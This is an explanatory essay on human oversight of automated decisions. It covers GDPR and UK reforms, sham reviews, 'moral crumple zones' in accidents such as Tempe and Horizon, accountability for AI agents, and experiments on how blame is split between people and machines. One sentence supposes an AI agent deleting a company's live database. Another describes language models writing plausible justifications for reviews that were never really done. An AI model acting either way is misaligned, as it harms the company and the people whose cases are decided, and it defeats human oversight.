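In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR. The amendment would turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which controllers may automate decisions. It would also make clear that a controller may decide by automation alone even if a human could have made the decision. PPC Land still described the amendment as a proposal in August 2026. It is separate from the AI Act changes that became law in July 2026, although people call both the Digital Omnibus.

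This would make it easier to rely on the contract exception, which now requires the controller to show that no less intrusive method would work. Companies would have less reason to appoint nominal reviewers, since they could automate openly and offer review to people who ask for it. Fewer people would have a human look at their case before the decision, but they would lose little if that review was only a formality. The change would matter less to the benefits agency, which relies on a law rather than a contract.

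The UK has already gone further by putting the core of the Working Party's test into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached by profiling (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 22A*). Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability. Presumably, the more a decision depends on a profile, the more a reviewer must do to count as involved, but the wording leaves this open.

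The general ban now covers only decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health data. Controllers may automate other significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. A British lender therefore has less reason than before to fake a review, but an office that decides on sickness benefit still has as much reason, because it can hardly avoid using health data.

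Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to rule out two-minute approvals, or to accept a weak form of review as meaningful.

### What the test can and cannot detect

Under Article 22, the controller bears the consequences of a sham review. The Amsterdam court made its orders against Uber, not against the two employees in Kraków who approved the deactivations. This makes sense, because Uber decided what those employees could see and how many cases they had to handle. A benefits agency that gives its officers two minutes per file risks having its decisions treated as unlawful, even if officers signed them. But Article 22 does not stop the agency from disciplining an officer for failing to review a file properly.

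The test does much less to address why a reviewer would make an effort. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, authority roughly matches causal power, and competence and data match epistemic access, but nothing in the test matches "fitting intentions". A court might infer from the results that officers had no reason to check, but the Working Party does not tell controllers in its guidelines to look at targets or pay.

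Proof is also hard to get, because the applicant sees only a letter with an officer's name on it. If the right to an explanation is limited to solely automated decisions, as the Amsterdam court held, an applicant may have to show that the review was a sham before getting the information that would reveal it. Putting the burden of proof on the controller helps once a case reaches court, but most applicants never get that far.

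Controllers can also manufacture the evidence that courts ask for. After the Uber ruling, a company might add a short scripted interview to every case and a written reason to every file. A language model can write a different, plausible paragraph for each of 10,000 approvals for very little money. The impact assessment that the Working Party recommends records what the controller intends reviewers to do, which may be very different from what they do when they are busy.

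Some evidence is harder to fake. Workload figures can show that nobody had time to read the files. Planting errors and recording whether officers catch them comes closest to showing whether an officer would have changed the decision if the flag had been false. Neither the Working Party nor the Amsterdam court asked for such a test, so an agency can satisfy them without finding out whether its officers notice mistakes.

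## How the nearest human comes to be blamed

In the 2023 Uber ruling, the company had to answer for the sham review, not the employees who carried it out. But after an accident, the first person to answer is often whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human who had only limited control over the technology takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation even if nobody planned it that way.

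### From autopilot lawsuits to a general pattern

The idea grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a 2015 study of aviation lawsuits that Elish wrote with Tim Hwang. Elish's 2016 Slate article, *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook*, recounts the main finding that responsibility still centered on the pilot even as automated systems took over more of the flying. American regulations still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this.

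The pattern begins when engineers and managers hand most of the control to a machine, usually because it does the routine work better. Formal responsibility stays with the operator, because a machine can't be punished and nobody rewrites the rules. Then the machine encounters a situation it can't handle and hands control back, sometimes within seconds, to a person who is out of practice and may not know what has gone wrong. That person makes a mistake or does nothing. Investigators and journalists reconstructing the event find this last human action first, because the decisions about design, staffing and maintenance that led to it were made earlier and by many more people.

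Safety certification can make blaming the pilot almost automatic. Under the American standards that Elish cites, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the plane crashes after such a handover, the autopilot has still met its specification, so only the pilot can have failed.

### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a relief valve stuck open. The operators had no gauge for the water level around the core, so they inferred it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

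Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error. The presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures, but it also described systemic problems, so its report was fairer to the operators than the headlines were. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the plant running. Elish adds that they had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. The blame placed on the operators was moral rather than legal. The criminal conviction that followed, in 1984, was of the operating company, for falsifying leak tests before the accident.

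The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 is a better example of a sudden handover. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer withdrew the protection that normally stops pilots from stalling the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected its own readings and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, and all 228 people on board died.

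French investigators listed the sensors, the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the training and the crew's response among the causes. American news reports led with the pilots. Some mentioned only much further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane.

Still, the pilots made a serious mistake. Elish accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time for a relatively simple recovery. But she argues that years of watching an autopilot had left the two junior pilots with little practice in flying by hand, and that the people who designed the job that way got much less attention. She does not argue against automation, which has made flying much safer.

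### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down. The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the driver.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB also found that Uber kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely looked at the recordings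 that would have shown drivers using their phones.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of drivers, and its lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works).

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

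After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the safety driver, the person with the least say in how Uber tested its cars. *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, nevertheless uses the crash to illustrate an "inability to name a single culprit".

Vasquez is only a partial example, however, because watching the road was her job and she could have looked up. Her lawyers disputed that she was watching the television show streaming on her phone, but not that she was looking away from the road. The case is still troubling because Uber had put one person alone in a car that seldom needed help, decades after psychologists had shown that people do this kind of job badly. Google had decided that it could not reasonably solve the handover problem and changed the focus of its self-driving programme. Some legal reforms reflect a similar view by giving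 the user of a self-driving car immunity while the system is driving.

### A jury that divided the blame

A civil jury can split fault among several parties, which a criminal court with one defendant cannot do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving through Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

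Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault. In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put 33% of the blame on the company and the rest on McGee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). Of the $243 million Tesla has to pay, $200 million is punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal is pending according to *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports the company.

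Tesla's defenders still cite the driver's fault, even after the jury divided the blame. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. This isn't convincing as it stands, because punitive damages punish Tesla for its own conduct, and McGee's carelessness cannot settle whether the company oversold its system. Electrek, an electric-car news site, stresses that the jury saw internal evidence and compared Tesla's marketing with what Autopilot could do. Elon Musk had said of an earlier version that drivers could almost take their hands off the wheel, while insisting that they must not.

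### Horizon: convicted on the computer's word

The nearest human can also be blamed for errors in accounting software that involves no AI. From 1999 Britain's Post Office used Horizon, a Fujitsu system whose bugs could make it look as if money was missing from a branch. The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to make up the difference. By 2015 the courts had convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting, with the Post Office itself bringing roughly 700 of the prosecutions. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 legislators quashed most of the remaining convictions in bulk.

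Horizon involved no sudden handover, so it does not follow all four steps. But the case helps test Elish's explanation of why some operators escape blame. Her example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine. A software error led it to give patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The blame went to the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because the technicians could not have known about the fault, and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries.

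The subpostmasters could not have known about Horizon's faults either, and the Post Office had years to look into them. Control of the evidence is a likelier explanation for the difference. The Post Office ran the system, investigated the shortfalls and prosecuted the suspects, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. A benefits agency that investigates its own officers, using records from its own system, has a similar advantage over them.

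### Writing the pattern into policy

A rule that requires human oversight can put someone in this position before anything goes wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, such as telling good recommendations from bad ones.

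If Green is right, human oversight policies fail to help and also do harm. An agency can more easily justify buying a flawed tool by promising that a human will catch its mistakes. When the human misses them, attention shifts from the people who bought and built the tool to the front-line worker. Green would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that there is evidence staff can oversee it. The public could then review the agency's case.

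The argument depends on how badly overseers perform. They perform badly in much of the research, but the airport officers in Buser and colleagues' study caught most of the smuggled items. Leaving people out can also be worse, as Michigan's automated fraud findings showed. Green's remedy is consistent with both points, because an agency could still rely on oversight that it had tested. The EU AI Act does not openly shift responsibility to the officer, but Article 14 itself does not require anyone to show that overseers catch errors in practice.

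Lawmakers also tend to require a human without deciding what role that person should have. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and W. Nicholson Price II distinguish nine roles. The examples from the benefits office are added here for illustration.

| Role | Purpose | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the system's decisions | The officer clears a false flag |
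| Resilience | Step in or stop the system in an emergency | The officer suspends it after a faulty update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | The officer explains why payment stopped |
| Dignitary | Respect the people affected | The officer listens to the applicant |
| Accountability | Take legal liability or censure | The officer faces a disciplinary hearing |
| Stand-in | Show that a human took part | The officer signs the letter |
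| Friction | Slow decisions down | Payment continues until the officer has read the file |
| "Warm body" | Preserve human jobs | The agency keeps the officer's post |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | The officer helps with an online form |

An officer can fill the accountability role without doing anything useful in the corrective one, because accountability requires only that the officer's name be on the decision. Legislators who want errors corrected but give the officer no time or information will still have someone to blame. Crootof, Kaminski and Price do not reject any of the roles outright, but they want the law to state which role the person is meant to fill and to provide what that role requires.

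### A named owner for every AI agent

Companies are now choosing who will answer for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The usual advice is to name someone. Pluralsight's *AI accountability* recommends that every agent in use have an identified human owner, not just a team, and McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* calls for at least one human role in each area of the business to oversee agents.

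In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether responsible governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed and 17% disagreed, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). One panellist, the chief executive Amit Shah, warned that talk of autonomous agents allows "blame laundering". In the article that presented the results, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe advise companies to name a human accountable for every decision and to govern the whole system, including the developers and the company that uses the agent.

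SmarterArticles objects that naming a responsible person is much easier than building a system of shared responsibility. A company may therefore do only the first, and move the blame from the agent to an employee who neither designed it nor had much power to stop it. That is a prediction, but some workers already have jobs like this. For *From Tool to Agent* (2026), Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management. In some of the jobs, the AI made a decision, such as refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer, which the researchers call an accountability-authority asymmetry. Sixteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the researchers did not speak to the managers who had chosen the systems.

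The reply is that unless a named person is responsible, nobody is held to account. Gallagher (2026), in *AI Agents Are Making Decisions for Your Business. Who’s Accountable?*, argues that "nobody specifically" becomes the default answer when something goes wrong. This argument has some merit, because if a whole department is responsible, each manager can blame another, but a customer who has lost money needs someone who is obliged to find out why.

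Both sides can be right, because having to explain what happened is different from being punished for it. A company can name one person who must investigate and report, without punishing that person for everyone else's decisions. It should name someone with real control over the agent, such as an owner who approved its permissions, can read its logs and can switch it off. If an owner needs a manager's consent to switch it off, the company should probably have named the manager.

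### When nobody seems to be responsible

Some philosophers have the opposite worry, that there may be nobody we can justly blame when a machine causes harm. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning while in use may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted.

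Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, describe a similar problem with AI agents. No single person controls the whole chain of causes, agents act faster than humans can intervene, and the law assumes human decisions made one after another. They write that when an agent fails, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". But they reject the excuse that the agent was autonomous, because if an agent deletes a company's live database, someone gave it permission to do so.

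Their second point fits the cases better than their first. Uber's managers removed the second crew member, Three Mile Island's managers kept the plant running, and the Post Office chose to prosecute. It can be hard to prove who decided what in a large organisation, but that doesn't mean nobody was responsible. A true responsibility gap exists only when an accident happens even though everyone took reasonable care. Such accidents are possible. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that systems can fail even when every component works as specified, and that we should generally assume operators acted in good faith. After an accident like that, people may still want someone to blame, and the operator is the easiest to find.

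### What separates a crumple zone from fair blame

Some operators who are blamed were in control, so they are not crumple zones. A Tesla driver in Texas crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

People also blame companies. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, much of the blame went to Boeing, which had not told pilots about important differences in a new flight-control system, as Kroll and colleagues describe. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Elish does not claim that every automated system has a moral crumple zone. She chose her accidents to illustrate the idea, and her evidence about the press is a handful of headlines,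 so her paper doesn't show how often the pattern occurs. Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines test part of her idea more directly.

Whether blame is fair depends partly on whether the operator missed a real chance to prevent the harm. The subpostmasters had no such chance, so they deserved none of the blame they received. Vasquez deserved some because she did have one. But blame is also unfair when an operator is held responsible for what other people did. Vasquez was careless, but she was also in a crumple zone, because she was the only person criminally convicted although Uber's managers had much more control over how the tests were run. McGee was careless too, but the jury also held Tesla responsible for its share of the harm, whether or not 33% was the right figure.

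The same can happen to a benefits officer who had time to open a file but didn't, and upheld a mistaken flag. If the agency had also ignored months of complaints about the address matching, the officer still deserves a reprimand, but the agency can't treat that as the end of the matter.

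## Experiments on how people divide blame between human and machine

The accidents Elish describes differ in so many ways that nobody can tell from them how much the machine's involvement affected the blame. An experimenter can isolate that effect by writing a short fictional case, called a vignette, and giving it to two groups of people with one detail changed, such as whether a computer or a person gave the advice.

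### Handing over a car or a bail decision

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (Avery, 2022) examines how people assign fault after a machine hands control or a decision to a person. In the first experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service each read 16 reports of crashes in which a partly self-driving car had told its driver to take over. The reports varied in how much practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handover the crash happened. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning equal fault.

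The average answer was 12.5, and none of the 16 reports averaged more than 28. When Avery asked new groups of 30 to divide the fault between the driver and the AI's developers, or between the driver and the company that created the AI, the averages were 12.5 and 15.4. Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, cause, blame and legal liability, and gave much the same answer to all of them.

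People clearly blamed the driver, but the crash reports can't show that they blamed the driver too much. In some reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more and would deserve most of the blame no matter who had been driving before.

Avery's bail experiment compared how people divide blame when a judge follows advice from an AI and when the advice comes from a human expert. Participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed. Auditors later concluded that the decision was possibly the result of racial bias. Half of the 130 participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and the other half that it came from a human expert with an equally good record. On average, participants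 put more of the blame on the judge when the adviser was an AI. On a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert.

The judge did the same thing in both versions, so the gap of about nine points is a much better measure of over-blaming than the lopsided answers about the crashes. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02) but modest, and much smaller than the imbalance in the crash answers. Even when the adviser was an AI, people put a good part of the fault on it.

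In a further test with 80 people, Avery told half of them about research showing that handovers set the recipient up to fail. Their average was 49.4, close to an even split, compared with 38.3 for the other half. This is encouraging for anyone defending an overseer in court, but the participants heard only one side. In a real trial, the other side would bring an expert to argue that the judge had plenty of time to think.

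### Cars with two drivers

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) describes cars with a main driver and a second driver who monitors the first and can step in. Either could be a human or a machine. In some cases, the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both made a mistake. In others, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver stepped in and swerved into a pedestrian.

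Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages of these ratings from the study's 2018 preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*. The last row comes from an experiment with 779 Americans, and the other rows come from one with 786.

| Who controls the car | What goes wrong | Blame on the human | Blame on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
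| Machine drives, human monitors | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |
| Machine drives, human monitors | Human wrongly swerves | 87 | 16 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | Machine wrongly swerves | 19 | 84 |
| Machine drives alone | Machine fails to avoid the pedestrian | 33 | 76 |

When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both did, they blamed the human more.

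People blamed a human driver who failed to correct another human about as much as one who failed to correct a machine, with ratings of 74 and 73. But they gave each of two machines sharing a car a rating of about 68, and a machine sharing with a human only 57 or 53. The human's presence therefore reduced the machine's blame without adding to the human's. In Elish's metaphor the human absorbs the impact, whereas here some of the blame disappeared, which benefits the manufacturer.

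The size of the effect varies widely. When both drivers made a mistake, participants in the two experiments in the table blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. In a version written to look like a newspaper article, the gap was about 11 points among 375 participants. Awad and colleagues then repeated that version with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, and the gap fell to 2.6 points.

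With so many participants, a gap of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale is still statistically significant, but it would hardly decide a verdict. Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers to improve their designs, and that national safety standards may be needed instead. Such standards may be justified for other reasons, but the best sample in the study gives little support to the argument about juries.

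### Doctors who accept or reject an AI's advice

In most mock-juror studies of medical cases, participants judge whether the doctor is at fault but aren't asked about the software company or the hospital. Such studies can't show how people divide the blame, but they show how an AI's advice changes what people think of the human who received it.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher score means less risk of liability. The analysis covers about 1,360 people who passed the comprehension checks.

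In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to a lay jury.

| AI's advice and the doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
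|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | High | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| High dose, accepted | High | 5.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| High dose, rejected | Standard | 4.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Unsurprisingly, the doctor with the worst rating in the table gave five times the standard dose against the AI's advice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support is more informative. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.2 points higher when the AI supported the dose, whether it was standard or high. They even gave a better rating to a doctor who gave the high dose on the AI's advice than to one who ignored the AI and gave the standard dose.

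This looks like the opposite of a moral crumple zone. In the cases where the doctor accepted the AI's advice, the advice was wrong, and people treated the doctor's reliance on it as an excuse.

By 2023, an American doctor gained only 0.4 points from the AI's support. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly stress that the overall pattern is the same as before, but the advantage of accepting AI advice shrank, whereas Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as AI became more common. The later experiment used a differently worded question and a more detailed description of the lawsuit, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

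The differences between countries were fairly small. German adults were slightly stricter than American adults and gave doctors a little less credit for following the AI. German doctors were the most lenient towards the doctor in the case, by about two-thirds of a point relative to American adults. They also seemed to give the AI's advice more weight than German adults did. These doctors all came from four university hospitals, so they may not judge as an experienced court expert would.

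### AI output as evidence against a radiologist

People can blame a human more for missing something when an AI found it than when the AI missed it too. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in every version of the case, but the AI's role varied. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

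Hindsight probably explains part of this. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's warning that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI alert makes this worse because it seems to prove that the bleeding was visible at the time.

An AI's correct flag doesn't prove that the radiologist who dismissed it was careless. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only 10 of them show bleeding. A radiologist who dismisses a flag after a proper look will usually be right, and one wrong dismissal that ends up in court is little evidence of how the radiologist handled the 90 false alarms. People who hear only that the AI found the bleeding can't know how many of its flags were false alarms.

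When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient against the radiologist from half to a third. Bernstein suggests that without this information, people tend to think of AI as magic.

Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In a 2026 follow-up, 282 participants considered a case in which the radiologist again missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The patient then received a drug that worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Some participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result, and others that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing it. According to Radiology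 Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found the radiologist at fault after one reading and 53% after two.

The second reading did not help the patient. People apparently gave the radiologist credit for taking more care, which is reasonable if the radiologist really looked again. But a hospital could require two readings mainly to protect itself, and a hurried radiologist could do either one in a few seconds.

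*Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of what the AI marked on each image. Evidence that a human disagreed with the AI will therefore often be easy to find. A benefits agency's system would also record every flag. If an officer clears a flagged applicant who later turns out to be a fraudster, the agency has a dated record that the officer overruled a correct flag. The record is much less likely to show how much other work the officer had that day.

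### Why people go easy on the machine

Avery suggests that people look for someone to blame who is capable of acting morally, and that they don't see a machine as capable of this. Participants in the bail experiment rated the AI's moral capacity at 18 out of 100, compared with 50 for the human expert and 63 for the judge, and they tended to find more fault with those they rated higher. But the correlation was weak, and Avery asked about moral capacity only after participants had assigned fault, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit the fault they had already assigned.

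The explanation also doesn't fit the car results well. People rated the machine's blame at 84 out of 100 when it alone made the mistake, so they were quite willing to blame something without a conscience. Some of them may have been blaming the company behind it, but then the explanation gives no reason for them to blame the company less when a human was in the car.

Being the last to act doesn't explain the discount either. When a human drove and a machine monitored, the machine had the final chance to save the pedestrian, and people still blamed the human more. Across the five experiments by Awad and colleagues, which driver acted last made little consistent difference.

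Perceived control explains the results better. A person alone in a fully automated car got a rating of 33, less than half the rating of a person who was supposed to monitor the machine. People seem to consider whether the human was allowed to intervene much more than whether a human in that position could realistically have done so. This would also explain why it helped to tell Avery's participants how handovers affect people. Awad and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open why people blamed the machine less.

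Elish argues that blaming the operator protects the technology. Avery rightly points out that people taking an online survey have no reason to protect a carmaker. Elish may still be right about companies and their lawyers, but these experiments suggest that both benefit from the public's existing tendency to blame the operator.

### What a short written case leaves out

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and answered alone, whereas a jury hears witnesses from both sides, receives instructions on the law and has to agree on a verdict. Avery notes that discussion can push groups towards more extreme positions, which would increase the blame on the human. Lawyers might reduce that blame by finding documents of a kind not included in the vignettes, such as the internal evidence that the jury saw in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

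Tobia and colleagues point out that most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The experiments still matter for those cases, since both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. But a rating of fault does not show who pays. In malpractice cases an insurer usually pays, and American judges generally don't let jurors treat a defendant's insurance as a reason to find fault.

The vignettes also describe only cases in which harm has occurred. Even if jurors would be harsher about a rejection that went wrong, a doctor who is confident that the AI's advice is dangerous may do better to reject it, because following it makes a lawsuit more likely.

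The biggest difference between these experiments and a benefits officer's situation is who assigns the blame. The participants had nothing to gain from their answer, but an agency investigating its own officer after a scandal has something to gain from blaming the officer, because it is partly responsible for any problem with the caseload or the software. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much an employer would blame an employee.

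### When the crumple-zone prediction holds

If the system stops a payment by mistake before any officer has seen the file, the case resembles that of the self-driving car, and people would probably blame mostly the agency or the software company. Elish's prediction that the human operator takes the blame fails in this case, and also when a machine overrules a human who was doing the right thing.

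When the system raises a false flag and an officer upholds it, people will probably blame the officer somewhat more than the software, because both made a mistake but the officer had the formal power to prevent the harm. The national car survey suggests that the gap could be very small, and it should shrink further if people learn how little time the officer had and how often the system is wrong.

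An officer who dismisses a correct flag is in a worse position, because the software was right and there is a record of it. The officer alone made the mistake, so this isn't a crumple zone in Elish's sense. But the radiology results suggest that people would judge the officer more harshly than if there had been no AI, and the chemotherapy results suggest that they would judge an officer less harshly for wrongly agreeing with the system.

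## What fear of blame does to an overseer's decisions

If people judge an officer more harshly for clearing a fraudster than for wrongly stopping a payment, the officer has a reason to stop payments whatever the file shows. But fear of blame might also make the officer read files more carefully, and in theory it costs far less than rewarding the officer for doing so.

### A fine for each missed error

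Yin and colleagues don't model fines, but their example is easy to extend. Suppose the agency stops rewarding correct decisions and instead fines the officer L for every false flag they let through. More effort makes a fine less likely, just as it made a reward more likely, so with an effort cost of e²/2 the officer chooses e = pL.

To get the officer to catch half of the false flags, the agency must set the fine, L, at 50 when one flag in 100 is false and at 500 when one in 1,000 is. The rewards had to be just as large, but the agency paid them on nearly every file, and it would rarely impose a fine. The officer misses half of the false flags, so the average fine is p × 0.5 × L, or 0.25 per file at either error rate. Extra basic pay of 0.375 per file would compensate the officer for both the fines and the effort, whereas the reward scheme cost almost 500 per file at the lower error rate.

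Fines therefore look like a bargain. But as the AI improves, fines become rarer and much larger, and who has to pay depends on luck. The table shows this for an officer who handles 4,000 files a year and always catches half of the false flags.

| False flags | Fine per missed error | Average fines per year | Average total per year | Chance of a year without fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 | almost 0% |
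| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 82% |

Among officers who check equally carefully, about one in seven loses nothing in a given year and another one in seven loses 2,000 or more when the rate of false flags is one in 1,000. When the rate is one in 10,000, most lose nothing and a few lose at least 5,000. A manager looking at the records would probably think those few were careless.

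### Why large penalties fail

Most employees could not pay such fines. If it takes five minutes to check a file well enough to catch half of the errors, a fine of 500 is worth about eight weeks of work, and a fine of 5,000 more than a year and a half. Employers can usually do no worse than dismiss someone, and this limit on penalties brings back incentive collapse. If the agency can't impose a penalty above 500, for example, effort falls to 0.05 at one false flag in 10,000, and the officer catches only one error in 20.

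The agency also has to find out about the error. If only one wronged applicant in five appeals and nobody else notices, each fine must be five times as large to have the same effect as if the agency found every error.

Risk-averse officers, who mind an uncertain loss more than a certain loss equal to its average, would want more than 0.375 per file or would look for another job. Something similar may happen in medicine. According to *Explainability matters* (2025), a paper on liability rules in healthcare, fear of lawsuits sometimes discourages doctors from specialising in fields such as emergency medicine, obstetrics and radiology.

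A penalty cannot make overseers catch errors they have no power to catch. Suppose the officer's screen shows so little that even full effort would reveal only one false flag in five. With a fine of 50 and one flag in 100 false, the officer's effort drops from 0.5 to 0.1, because trying harder now achieves less. The officer catches 2% of the errors instead of 50%, and the average fine nearly doubles, to 0.49 per file. If the officer has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a clearance that nobody acts on, even a very large fine has no effect except to reduce the officer's income.

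### Defensive acceptance and defensive escalation

An overseer who fears blame can reduce the risk by choosing the decision that is easiest to defend, without reading more carefully. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, call a decision defensive if a manager deliberately picks an option that is second best for the organisation to protect themselves. An overseer can do this by upholding an output they believe is wrong (defensive acceptance) or by passing a case they could decide themselves to someone more senior (defensive escalation).

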